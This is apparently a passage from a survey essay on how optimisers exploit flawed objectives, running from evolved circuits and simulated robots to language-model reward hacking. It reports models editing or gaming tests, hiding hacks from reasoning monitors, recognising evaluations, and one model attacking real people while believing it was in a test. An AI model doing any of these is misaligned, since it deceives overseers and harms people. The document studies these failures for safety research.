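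### A soldering iron and the order of the switches

Some of the oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Once reloaded onto the board, though, the same circuits worked whether the iron was on or off. They failed if the PC set the switches in a different order while loading them.

Bird and Layzell think the circuit needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only one switching sequence produced. A tiny disturbance in the power supply then seems to have knocked it out of that state. The soldering iron exposed this weakness, but the circuit did not rely on the iron. Adding "soldering iron on or off" to the test conditions might therefore have produced a circuit that tolerated the iron but still needed that switching sequence.

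Setting the switches in random order at every load is a better remedy and takes almost no extra time, though the search may need longer to find a circuit that works. Garvie and colleagues loaded random configurations between tests to solve a similar problem caused by leftover charge.

Some of Layzell's other circuits used the oscilloscope as a path to 0 volts and stopped working when someone unplugged it. A later simulation did help in this case, by showing that one of these circuits worked in SPICE when a resistor replaced the oscilloscope.

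### Hide-and-seek with random layouts

Simulated agents can exploit the rules of their simulator. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. At each step, hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers earned the opposite. Each game had one to three players per team, three to nine movable boxes, and randomly placed walls and rooms.

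The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. The seekers learned to climb in using ramps, so the hiders began locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. After 380 million games, the seekers were dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box, and riding it to the shelter. The researchers had expected the contest to end once the hiders locked the ramps away.

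A simulated agent standing on a box could grab it and move, taking the box along. This worked because the force that moved the agents didn't push back on anything, and it acted whether or not they were on the ground. A person standing on a crate can't drag it along, because their feet push it backward as hard as their hands pull it forward.

Random layouts did not stop the seekers from box surfing, because the movement rule was the same in every layout. They may have helped the seekers discover it, since box surfing appeared in all three settings with random walls and in none of the four without walls. This comparison is imperfect because those four settings removed the walls instead of fixing them in place, which made it a different game. Still, Baker and colleagues think varied environments help agents discover new uses for objects, and those uses need not be ones the designer wants.

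The competition also worked like adversarial training, with the hiders as the adversary. They learned to lock every box before building a shelter. This defense was only partial because teams of one or two often ran out of time, and it left the faulty rule in place.

A better fix is to let agents push themselves only when they touch the ground. That takes a small change to the program and then hundreds of millions of games to retrain. Randomizing the rule, so that pushing in midair works only in some games, would be less reliable because these agents have memory. They could climb onto a box, see whether it moves, and surf when it does.

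Packt Hub, a technology news site, relays four exploits from OpenAI's list, including box surfing. In the other three, hiders used errors in contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, and, in rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it forever. The researchers stopped hiders from running away with a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-meter square. OpenAI says that agents find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine "quite often".

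A second physics engine might expose the tricks with ramps. *H2-COMPACT* (2025) trains a humanoid robot's policy in a fast simulator, Isaac Gym, with random ground contact, body mass and pushes. The policy then has to work in MuJoCo, a slower simulator, before it goes to the robot. This is like testing an evolved circuit on a second chip. A second engine wouldn't expose box surfing, because anyone who moved the game to it would copy the movement rule too.

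### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person repeatedly watches two short clips of a simulated agent and picks the better one. A program learns a reward from these choices, and the agent trains on that reward. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

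Varying the object's mass, friction or color would have changed nothing, since the hand would still have blocked the view. Varying the camera's position would have helped only if the change was large. If the camera is 100 cm from a 5 cm object and a 10 cm hand hovers 20 cm in front of the object, moving the camera 10 cm to one side shifts the hand by only 2.5 cm relative to the object, which stays hidden. A 10 cm move is as large as the whole range over which Tobin and colleagues moved their camera. A view from the side would show the gap between hand and object.

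OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. It could instead have added a second camera, though this would have meant more work for the judges. Teaching a backflip with the same method took about 900 choices and less than an hour of a person's time, so even doubling the viewing time would have been practical. Since the robot was simulated, the program could also have checked whether the object rose with the hand, but this would have brought back the handwritten rules that the method was supposed to replace.

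### Grasps that only work in a simulator

*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) gives the clearest recent example of contact errors that survived domain randomization. In it, robot arms learn in simulation to assemble parts, for example by inserting a rod into a hole. An earlier setup, OmniReset, gave the gripper's pads a friction coefficient of 100, which made training easy, but rubber on a dry surface is usually around 1. Training randomized the objects' masses and added noise to the policy's observations, but it kept the pad friction fixed.

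Two pads that each press with force N can hold a weight of up to 2 × μ × N, where μ is the friction coefficient. This coefficient also determines how far a surface can tilt away from the pad before it slips.

| Friction coefficient | Force per pad to hold 100 grams | Largest tilt without slipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 newton | 27° |
| 2 | 0.25 newtons | 63° |
| 100 | 0.005 newtons | 89° |

At 100, almost any touch counts as a grasp, and the object stays fixed between the pads in positions that no real gripper could hold. Doubling the object's mass raises the required force to 0.01 newtons, which is still negligible, so randomizing the mass doesn't penalize a bad grasp.

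Two other common kinds of randomization would also have missed it. One is applying random forces to objects, which *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025) does to imitate physical effects that its simulator lacks. But two pads with a friction coefficient of 100, each pressing with 1 newton, can resist up to 200 newtons. The other is randomizing the object's own friction, which would have had no effect because the simulator used the larger of the two surfaces' coefficients, which was always the pads' 100.

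The direct solution is to train with realistic friction, but *A Balanced Data Diet* reports that when policies were trained from scratch with friction coefficients of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, only the policy at 2 learned stably. The researchers therefore used 2, which reduces the false grasps but probably doesn't eliminate them. Each run kept its friction constant, so starting with high friction and gradually lowering it might still work, much as ADR gradually widens its ranges.

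They also noticed that policies with a clean grasp and a direct insertion transferred to the real robot better than policies that exploited simulated contact, though they don't give counts for the two groups. Some policies used the board under the parts to turn an object around. The real board was slippery acrylic, which made this harder and also reflected the robot into its own camera, so the researchers covered it with tape. That was reasonable for an experiment, but it changed the real setup to suit the policy.

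In another failure, the policy kept dropping a nut onto a bolt and flipping the nut over instead of screwing it on. The researchers suspect a different cause here: the reward required a particular side of the nut to face up, even though both sides are the same. After they removed this requirement and adjusted the scale of the robot's movements, the new policy completed the task. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't establish that the reward caused the failure.

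Other recent projects randomize more of the contact model. *TopoRetarget* (2026) varies the size of the robot's collision shapes by up to 10% either way, so a policy can't rely on contact happening at an exact distance. *RoboPSer* (2026), where a robot hand spins a pen, fits some contact parameters to the real system, randomizes around the fitted values, and leaves the other contact parameters fixed. Neither paper reports an exploit of anything left fixed. According to *PIN-WM* (2025), randomizing everything makes learning harder and policies more conservative.

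Researchers can also look for faults before training. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) proposes checks for objects with moving parts, such as cabinets. The program loads the object, adds up how deeply its parts overlap, lets it settle, and checks whether it drifts by more than a millimeter or keeps swinging untouched. These checks don't depend on any policy's score, so training can't reward a policy for fooling them. However, they find only faults that show up at rest, so a gripper with unrealistic friction would pass.

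### The four kinds, and what each remedy costs

| Exploit | Kind of loophole | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliased oscillator | Scoring flaw | Filter, converter or random sampling rate | A little extra equipment |
| Evolved radio | Fixed detail, helped by a scoring flaw | Shielding in some tests, and no lasting reward for noise | A more complicated test, perhaps a harder search |
| Dependence on switch order | Fixed detail | Random order at each load | Perhaps a longer search |
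| Dependence on the oscilloscope | Fixed detail | Varied output load | A second way to measure the output |
| Box surfing | Fixed detail | A corrected movement rule | Retraining |
| Running away with a box | Scoring flaw | Penalty for leaving | One more rule to set by hand |
| Hand in front of the camera | Scoring flaw | Depth cues or a second view | Design work or judges' time |
| Implausible grasps | Fixed detail | Lower pad friction | Training fails below 2 |
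| Flipping the nut | Scoring flaw (suspected) | Accept either side | Little |

None of these exploits depended on added noise, unlike the light seeker that needed doubled sensor noise to drive forward. More of the same variation would not have reliably closed any of them either. Most of the remedies take little work once someone knows the mechanism, but finding the mechanism takes a lot. The researchers tried only the converter, the penalty for leaving, the depth cues, the change to the nut's reward and the partial reduction in friction. The other remedies are inferences from how each exploit worked.

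A single case proves that an exploit is possible, but the exploit could occur in half of all runs or in one of ten thousand. Most of these reports don't say how many runs the researchers inspected. Bird and Layzell report how many successful oscillators evolved, but not how many radios. Box surfing is better documented because it appeared under several settings, though all were versions of one game with the same movement rule.

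Published reports probably overrepresent striking exploits, such as a circuit that turns into a radio, because they make better stories than ordinary failures. They also leave out exploits that nobody noticed. An aliased oscillator, for example, looks perfect until someone measures it another way.

Estimating a rate would require an independent measurement of every finished design from a series of runs, including those that seem fine. If 100 such checks found no exploits, the true rate would probably be below 3%. That figure would cover only exploits that the second measurement can detect. Layzell's converter would have detected the aliased oscillators, but the radios scored well on it.

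## Experiments with learned simulators, reward models and graders

People built the instruments and physics engines behind those exploits, so once someone understood an exploit, there was usually a particular rule or part to fix. A learned objective is a score or simulator fitted to data, such as a network that predicts the next frame of a video game or which of two answers a person would prefer. Any error is spread over thousands or millions of weights, so there is no such rule to fix.

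An optimizer exploits a learned objective by moving to inputs that the network scores too high. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true score of 0.50, and the network's score for each has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest score will be about 0.82. With a million candidates it will be about 0.99, though the winner's true score will still be 0.50. The same selection effect occurs with a handful of sampled chips, but a learned objective makes it worse because a network is usually most accurate near its training examples, and a search can move far from them.

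### An agent that put out fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) describes an agent that cheated a learned simulator of this kind, which researchers call a world model. The task was a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs from across a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. The experiment had five steps:

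1. A player that moved at random played 10,000 games while a program recorded them.
2. One network learned to compress each frame of the game into 64 numbers.
3. A second network, which had memory, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die.
4. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the 1,088 weights of a small controller so that it survived as long as possible inside the second network's predictions.
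5. The finished controller played the real game.

In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that had effects impossible in the real game. Its movements kept the monsters from firing a single fireball in some games, and if a fireball began to form, they put it out.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons. The prediction network had learned only from random play, so it was often wrong in situations that random play doesn't reach. The controller also received the network's hidden state as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

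Their remedy was to add randomness. The network predicts a range of possible next frames, and the program draws one of them. A setting called the temperature controls how often the program draws unlikely ones. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each over 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
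| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random player scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers from the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful, despite nearly perfect scores in the model. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the model. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later paper on the same experiment, explains that an agent able to survive in the noisier model can do well in the cleaner original.

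At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the network never predicts a change from "no fireball" to "fireball", so the monsters never shoot, whatever the controller does, and the controller isn't really cheating. Raising the temperature therefore both restored the fireballs and made the exploit harder to carry out, and the table can't separate these effects. With 100 games per row, the gap between 868 and 1,092 is probably not due to luck in the games, but it could be due to luck in training.

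An intermediate amount of randomness worked best, as in Jakobi's group's experiments with sensor noise. Here, though, the training scores fell steadily as the temperature rose, so someone without access to the real game could not have used them to identify 1.15 as the best setting, and might well have chosen 0.10.

Changing the temperature also leaves the network unchanged. For example, the model can't track the number of monsters at any temperature, though this flaw appears to be harmless. *Dropout's Dream Land* switched off random parts of the network, so the agent trained in many slightly different learned simulators. This is closer to domain randomization than raising the temperature is.

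### Penalties where several models disagree

Randomness works best against exploits that need exact control. Another remedy is to train several networks on the same recordings and keep the agent away from situations where they give different predictions. MOReL and MOPO, two methods from 2020, are the standard examples, both designed for agents that have to learn entirely from existing recordings. MOReL ends a simulated episode with a large penalty as soon as two networks disagree about the next state by more than a set threshold. MOPO subtracts a penalty at every step:

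penalized reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u estimates how wrong the model might be about action *a* in state *s*, and λ (lambda) sets how cautious the agent should be. For u, MOPO uses the widest margin of error that any of its networks predicts, which is related to how much the networks disagree but isn't the same thing. If u never understates the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized score can't exceed its real score, so the agent gains nothing by exploiting the model.

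An error that all the networks share never shows up as disagreement, and the same is true of SPiDR's robot simulators. Learned models have an advantage over those simulators because networks with different random starting weights tend to make different predictions about situations missing from the data. But misleading data will still give them all the same error. For example, if all the recordings come from a robot with cold motors, every network learns how cold motors behave.

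Researchers still use learned simulators, partly because they can run faster than many conventional ones, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out in its retelling of the Doom experiment. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained an agent called Dreamer 4 inside a model fitted to recorded play of the game Minecraft. The agent then mined diamonds in the real game, a task that takes thousands of actions. The model must have been roughly right about whatever the agent relied on, but it may have contained many exploitable errors that this search didn't find.

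### Reward models and the size of their errors

The other common learned objective is a reward model, which scores a language model's answers. It learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, much as OpenAI's program learned from choices between clips of the robot that held its hand in front of the camera.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model, the language model as it was before this training. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to this problem. If training works perfectly, then for each question

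new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(r/λ) / Z

where r is the reward model's score, λ is now the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The exponential has a large effect. In an invented example, every possible answer to a question is equally good, but a reward model overrates one answer in 1,000 by 5 points. If a developer averages the scores of five such models, each model might overrate a different one in 1,000 answers, which leaves an average error of only 1 point on each of those answers. Alternatively, all five might overrate the same answers, and the average error on them stays at 5 points.

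| Penalty λ | Overrated answers after training, one model | Five models with separate errors | Five models with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 13% | 1.3% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 3.6% | 96% |

With a weak penalty, an error that affected one answer in 1,000 comes to affect nearly all of them. Using five models almost eliminates the problem if they make different errors, but doesn't help if they all make the same ones.

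Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove general versions of both statements. The loss from training on a flawed reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ. If the models' errors are unbiased, the result of training on an ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward as the ensemble grows, but shared errors persist. These results assume a perfect optimizer, so ordinary training might exploit an error less thoroughly than the table suggests.

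They also show that the gain in true reward equals the covariance, over the base model's answers, between an answer's true reward and its factor e^(r/λ)/Z. A developer can therefore estimate the gain before training, using samples from only the base model, but the estimate requires each sample's true reward, which the developer lacks. Also, if the exploit occurs in one answer in 10,000, a set of 1,000 samples will contain no example of it about 90% of the time, even though training may later make it common.

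### Why a shared base means shared errors

Before this theory existed, Thomas Coste and colleagues showed in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking, the usual name in reinforcement learning for exploiting a scoring flaw. One rule they tried gives each answer the lowest score from any model in the ensemble, just as Thompson and Layzell used the lowest score from four chips. To measure the damage from reward hacking, Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences.

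In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) varied how much the reward models in an ensemble had in common. A reward model is normally a language model that has been pretrained on a huge amount of text and then fine-tuned to predict people's choices. In some ensembles, the members differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. In others, they came from separate pretraining runs with different seeds.

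Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model, and the ensembles whose models were pretrained separately generalized better. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Some exploits survived because every model in the ensemble made similar errors.

The likely reason is that fine-tuning changes a model much less than pretraining does. The fine-tuning seed typically affects details such as the order of the examples and the starting values of a few new weights, while the features the model uses to judge an answer mostly come from pretraining. Five reward models with the same pretrained base therefore tend to share weaknesses, as five chips from one batch do.

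The formula for averaging two of Meeden's light sensors extends to any number of models. If each of n models has an error of variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.8, five models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above 1.25. With ρ = 0.2, five are equivalent to about 2.8, and the limit is 5. Once the ensemble has a few members, lowering the correlation is therefore more useful than adding models. These correlations are made up, and the formula describes typical errors, whereas an optimizer looks for extreme ones.

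Separate pretraining can't remove errors that come from the comparisons. If the people who judged the answers usually preferred long ones, every model trained on their choices will probably give long answers higher scores. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that training against one reward model could fail to raise the score given by another model trained on the same data. A second model can therefore reveal an error peculiar to the first, but agreement between them is weak evidence that an answer is good.

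### Renaming the trains

In mathematics, logic and programming, a program can check answers, so training doesn't need a reward model. Developers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The grader is often an ordinary program rather than a learned one, but it may check only part of what people want.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies the problem in a toy task. A language model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table and give all twelve digits in order. The grader checks only the last pair, so an answer with the other five pairs wrong earns the same reward as a correct one. Adding more tables and starting digits wouldn't close this loophole, because the grader would still ignore the first ten digits. A grader that checked one pair at random would have a five-in-six chance of catching an answer in which only the last pair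 is right. The experiment uses the full correct answers only in audits.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses a method much closer to testing a circuit on several chips. In each task, a language model is given descriptions of some trains, told which ones go east, and asked to find a rule that explains this, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A grader then applies the rule to the same trains and checks the results.

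Some models just listed the answers, such as "train 0 goes east" and "train 3 goes east", instead of looking for a rule. One answer from GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, was harder to spot because it had the form of a general rule, but its conditions were the names of individual cars.

To detect these shortcuts, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car after the model has answered, then apply the same rule again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails. The names are varied here as details of a simulator are in domain randomization. Because the renaming happens after the model has answered, the model can't adapt its answer to the new names, whereas a policy with memory can often adapt to a randomized simulator.

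Shortcuts were much more common on hard tasks, with 40 across all models in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. They also increased with more reasoning. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Models trained without RLVR produced none, but they differed from the others in many ways, so this comparison alone can't show that RLVR caused the shortcuts.

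A training experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained two copies of one model in the same way except for the grader. With the plain grader, a gap between scores on the original and new names opened partway through training and kept growing, while with the grader that renames things, it stayed near zero throughout. The experiment included only two trained models and only tasks about trains, but the result is what one would expect from the argument for multi-condition evaluation.

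However, the renaming doesn't change colors, lengths or other attributes. If every train in a task has a different combination of attributes, a model could list the eastbound trains by their attributes instead of their names, and this list would pass under any renaming. Testing the rule on new trains would catch such a list.

### Hidden tests and stricter instructions

Programming gives a model more ways to cheat, since it may be able to read or edit the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating by changing the tests so that they contradict the written task. A model can then pass only by violating its instructions, so every pass counts as cheating. The benchmark includes short programming problems and larger repairs to real software. On one version of the repairs, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time.

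They then changed the conditions, with these results on tasks whose tests contradict each other:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
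| Option to stop and ask for a person | Repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | Repairs | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

The strict instructions told the model to stop if a test was wrong and not to force the code to pass. On short problems, they nearly eliminated cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5, though the company's o3 model still cheated 33% of the time. The instructions made much less difference on the more realistic repairs, which suggests that a fix tested only on easy tasks may not work on others. The option to stop had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 than on the two OpenAI models.

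Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered the models' performance on the original, solvable tasks. The drop in cheating is partly true by definition, because a model can hardly produce the wrong value a test requires on purpose if it can't see the test. Hiding the tests removed the opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show that the models would cheat less if they could see them.

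Making the tests read-only restored legitimate performance. It stopped models from editing the tests, which was Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating. Models could still write code that recognizes a particular test, or redefine "equals" so that every comparison succeeds. GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of methods, so blocking one left others available.

All these changes came after training, so they measure how finished models respond to different conditions. The models are also out of date. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

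### Tests held back from training

A developer can also keep a stricter grader out of training and use it only to audit the result. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) does this with four open models trained on 1,461 programming tasks. The reward comes only from a leaky grader, meaning one that a model can fool. The difference between the pass rates under the two graders shows how much of the apparent success comes from exploiting the leak.

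Scoring a model with a strict grader that was not used in training is like testing a circuit on a fifth chip after evolving it on four. The strict grader stays independent only as long as nobody optimizes against it. A developer who trains fifty models and releases the one with the best strict score has used the strict grader as part of the search.

Failing a hidden test isn't proof of cheating, because a program can contain an honest mistake that the visible tests miss. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore uses a monitor that judges the program with access to its code and both the visible and hidden tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting cheating by coding models. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection only minimally.

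*Countdown-Code* also reports that after models had trained in a small artificial environment where they could cheat, they cheated more on other, more realistic programming tasks. At the highest rate, a model with 7 billion parameters cheated in 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. This has no good parallel in hardware. When Thompson moved the tone discriminator to another part of the chip, its exploit worked less well. But a language model can learn a general strategy, such as looking for a way around the tests, that still works when every detail of the task has changed. Varying those details might even favor the general strategy over narrower ones.

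### Penalties that teach concealment

A developer can add a monitor that checks for cheating and penalize whatever it flags, instead of improving the grader. The penalty makes the monitor part of the objective, so training can exploit the monitor's errors as well as the grader's.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested penalizing detected hacks and removing them from the training data, using six toy environments and a very small language model. Each method nearly eliminated the hacks that the monitor could detect but left high rates of hacks that it couldn't.

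The paper's own method, GRAFT, lets the model learn to hack but concentrates that learning in a removable set of weights. In one experiment, the model used trivial tests to cheat in up to 38% of its attempts during this phase. After the researchers deleted those weights, cheating of all types fell to nearly zero. The method seems to work because it gives the model little incentive to avoid the monitor. It is unclear whether it works as well in the largest models.

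Google found the same effect in a model's written reasoning, which the model produces before its answer and developers read to see what the model is doing. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on this reasoning.

| Measure | Change during training |
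|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that openly discussed shortcuts had fallen by more than half and that training was going well. If the 26% increase is a fair measure of the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while hacks the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. In that case, much of the 61% drop must reflect fewer words about each hack or fewer mentions of hacking in general.

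In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the amount of hacking language stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure caused the drop. Such pressure can remove the evidence of a scoring flaw without fixing the flaw.

### Where the analogy with hardware breaks down

An evolved circuit has to work in the physical world, so even if its fitness score is misleading, an engineer can put it on a new chip, play it a tone, and measure the output with a different instrument. The Doom controller could be tested in the real game, and Helff and colleagues could use logic to decide whether a rule was about trains or about names. In all these cases, the test that exposes the exploit doesn't depend on the objective the search exploited.

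For many goals given to language models, there may be no such measurement. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model's answers have become more honest or only more convincing. A second reward model may not settle this, because it learns from the same kind of human judgments as the first. Asking new people is better, but the same convincing answers may fool them too. Every available check may have the same flaw, just as every chip in an experiment may have an identical oscilloscope attached.

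Ten chips sample the actual variation between chips, but ten reward models sample only the variation between ways of fitting a network to some data. Adding more reward models therefore can't show how far the data are from what people want. Coste and colleagues could show that ensembles helped because they had decided in advance to treat one large reward model as the truth, and no such model exists for real users.

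Partial substitutes exist. Some long tasks have results that anyone can check later, such as whether a program keeps working or a forecast comes true. People can also judge an answer more carefully than they did for the training data, with more time or with tools, but doing so for every answer is too expensive. A developer can also collect new comparisons on the trained model's current answers and refit the reward model to them. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest a similar loop for world models, in which the agent explores the real environment and the world model learns from what the agent finds. The hardware equivalent is replacing the test chips every time evolution finds a quirk in them. Refitting works only if the new data expose the error, so for a reward model it again depends on judges who aren't fooled.

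Exploits of learned simulators are easier to deal with than exploits of physics in one respect, because a designer loses nothing by suppressing them. Thompson's circuit really did distinguish the tones, and an engineer might be glad to use whatever effect made that possible. But a way of moving that puts out fireballs only in a learned simulator is of no use outside it.

### Models that recognize a test

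Varied testing also relies on a design behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. A circuit can behave differently under test only if something physical is different, such as an instrument connected to its output pin. A robot policy with memory can identify which simulator it is in. A language model can respond to features that tests tend to share, such as an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave or a fictional company.

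There is evidence that current models do this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reviews Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos 5.2 and reports a score for each transcript of an automated behavioral audit. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge rates it from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

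The ratings come from a learned judge, so they may contain errors. They also don't show which way the choices changed. As cheema argues, a model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test would be no problem, and Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much Mythos 5.2's behavior changes. The obvious experiment is to run the same scenario with and without the features that reveal it as a test, as Jakobi's group ran the same evolution with and without noise.

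A model can also make the opposite mistake and take reality for a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, when the model attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated as part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

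This second finding casts doubt on whether the model's stated belief about being in a simulation explains what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

Good behavior in a test is harder to interpret. Developers can vary the task, the tools, the names and the instructions, but if every condition is recognizably a test, they have left one detail fixed. Domain randomization addresses the same problem in robots by varying the simulators so much that the real world looks like one more of them. For a language model, the tests would have to be indistinguishable from ordinary use, and a more capable model can probably detect smaller differences. Drawing test cases from real use helps, but developers can't safely stage the situations that worry them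 most with real people and real systems.
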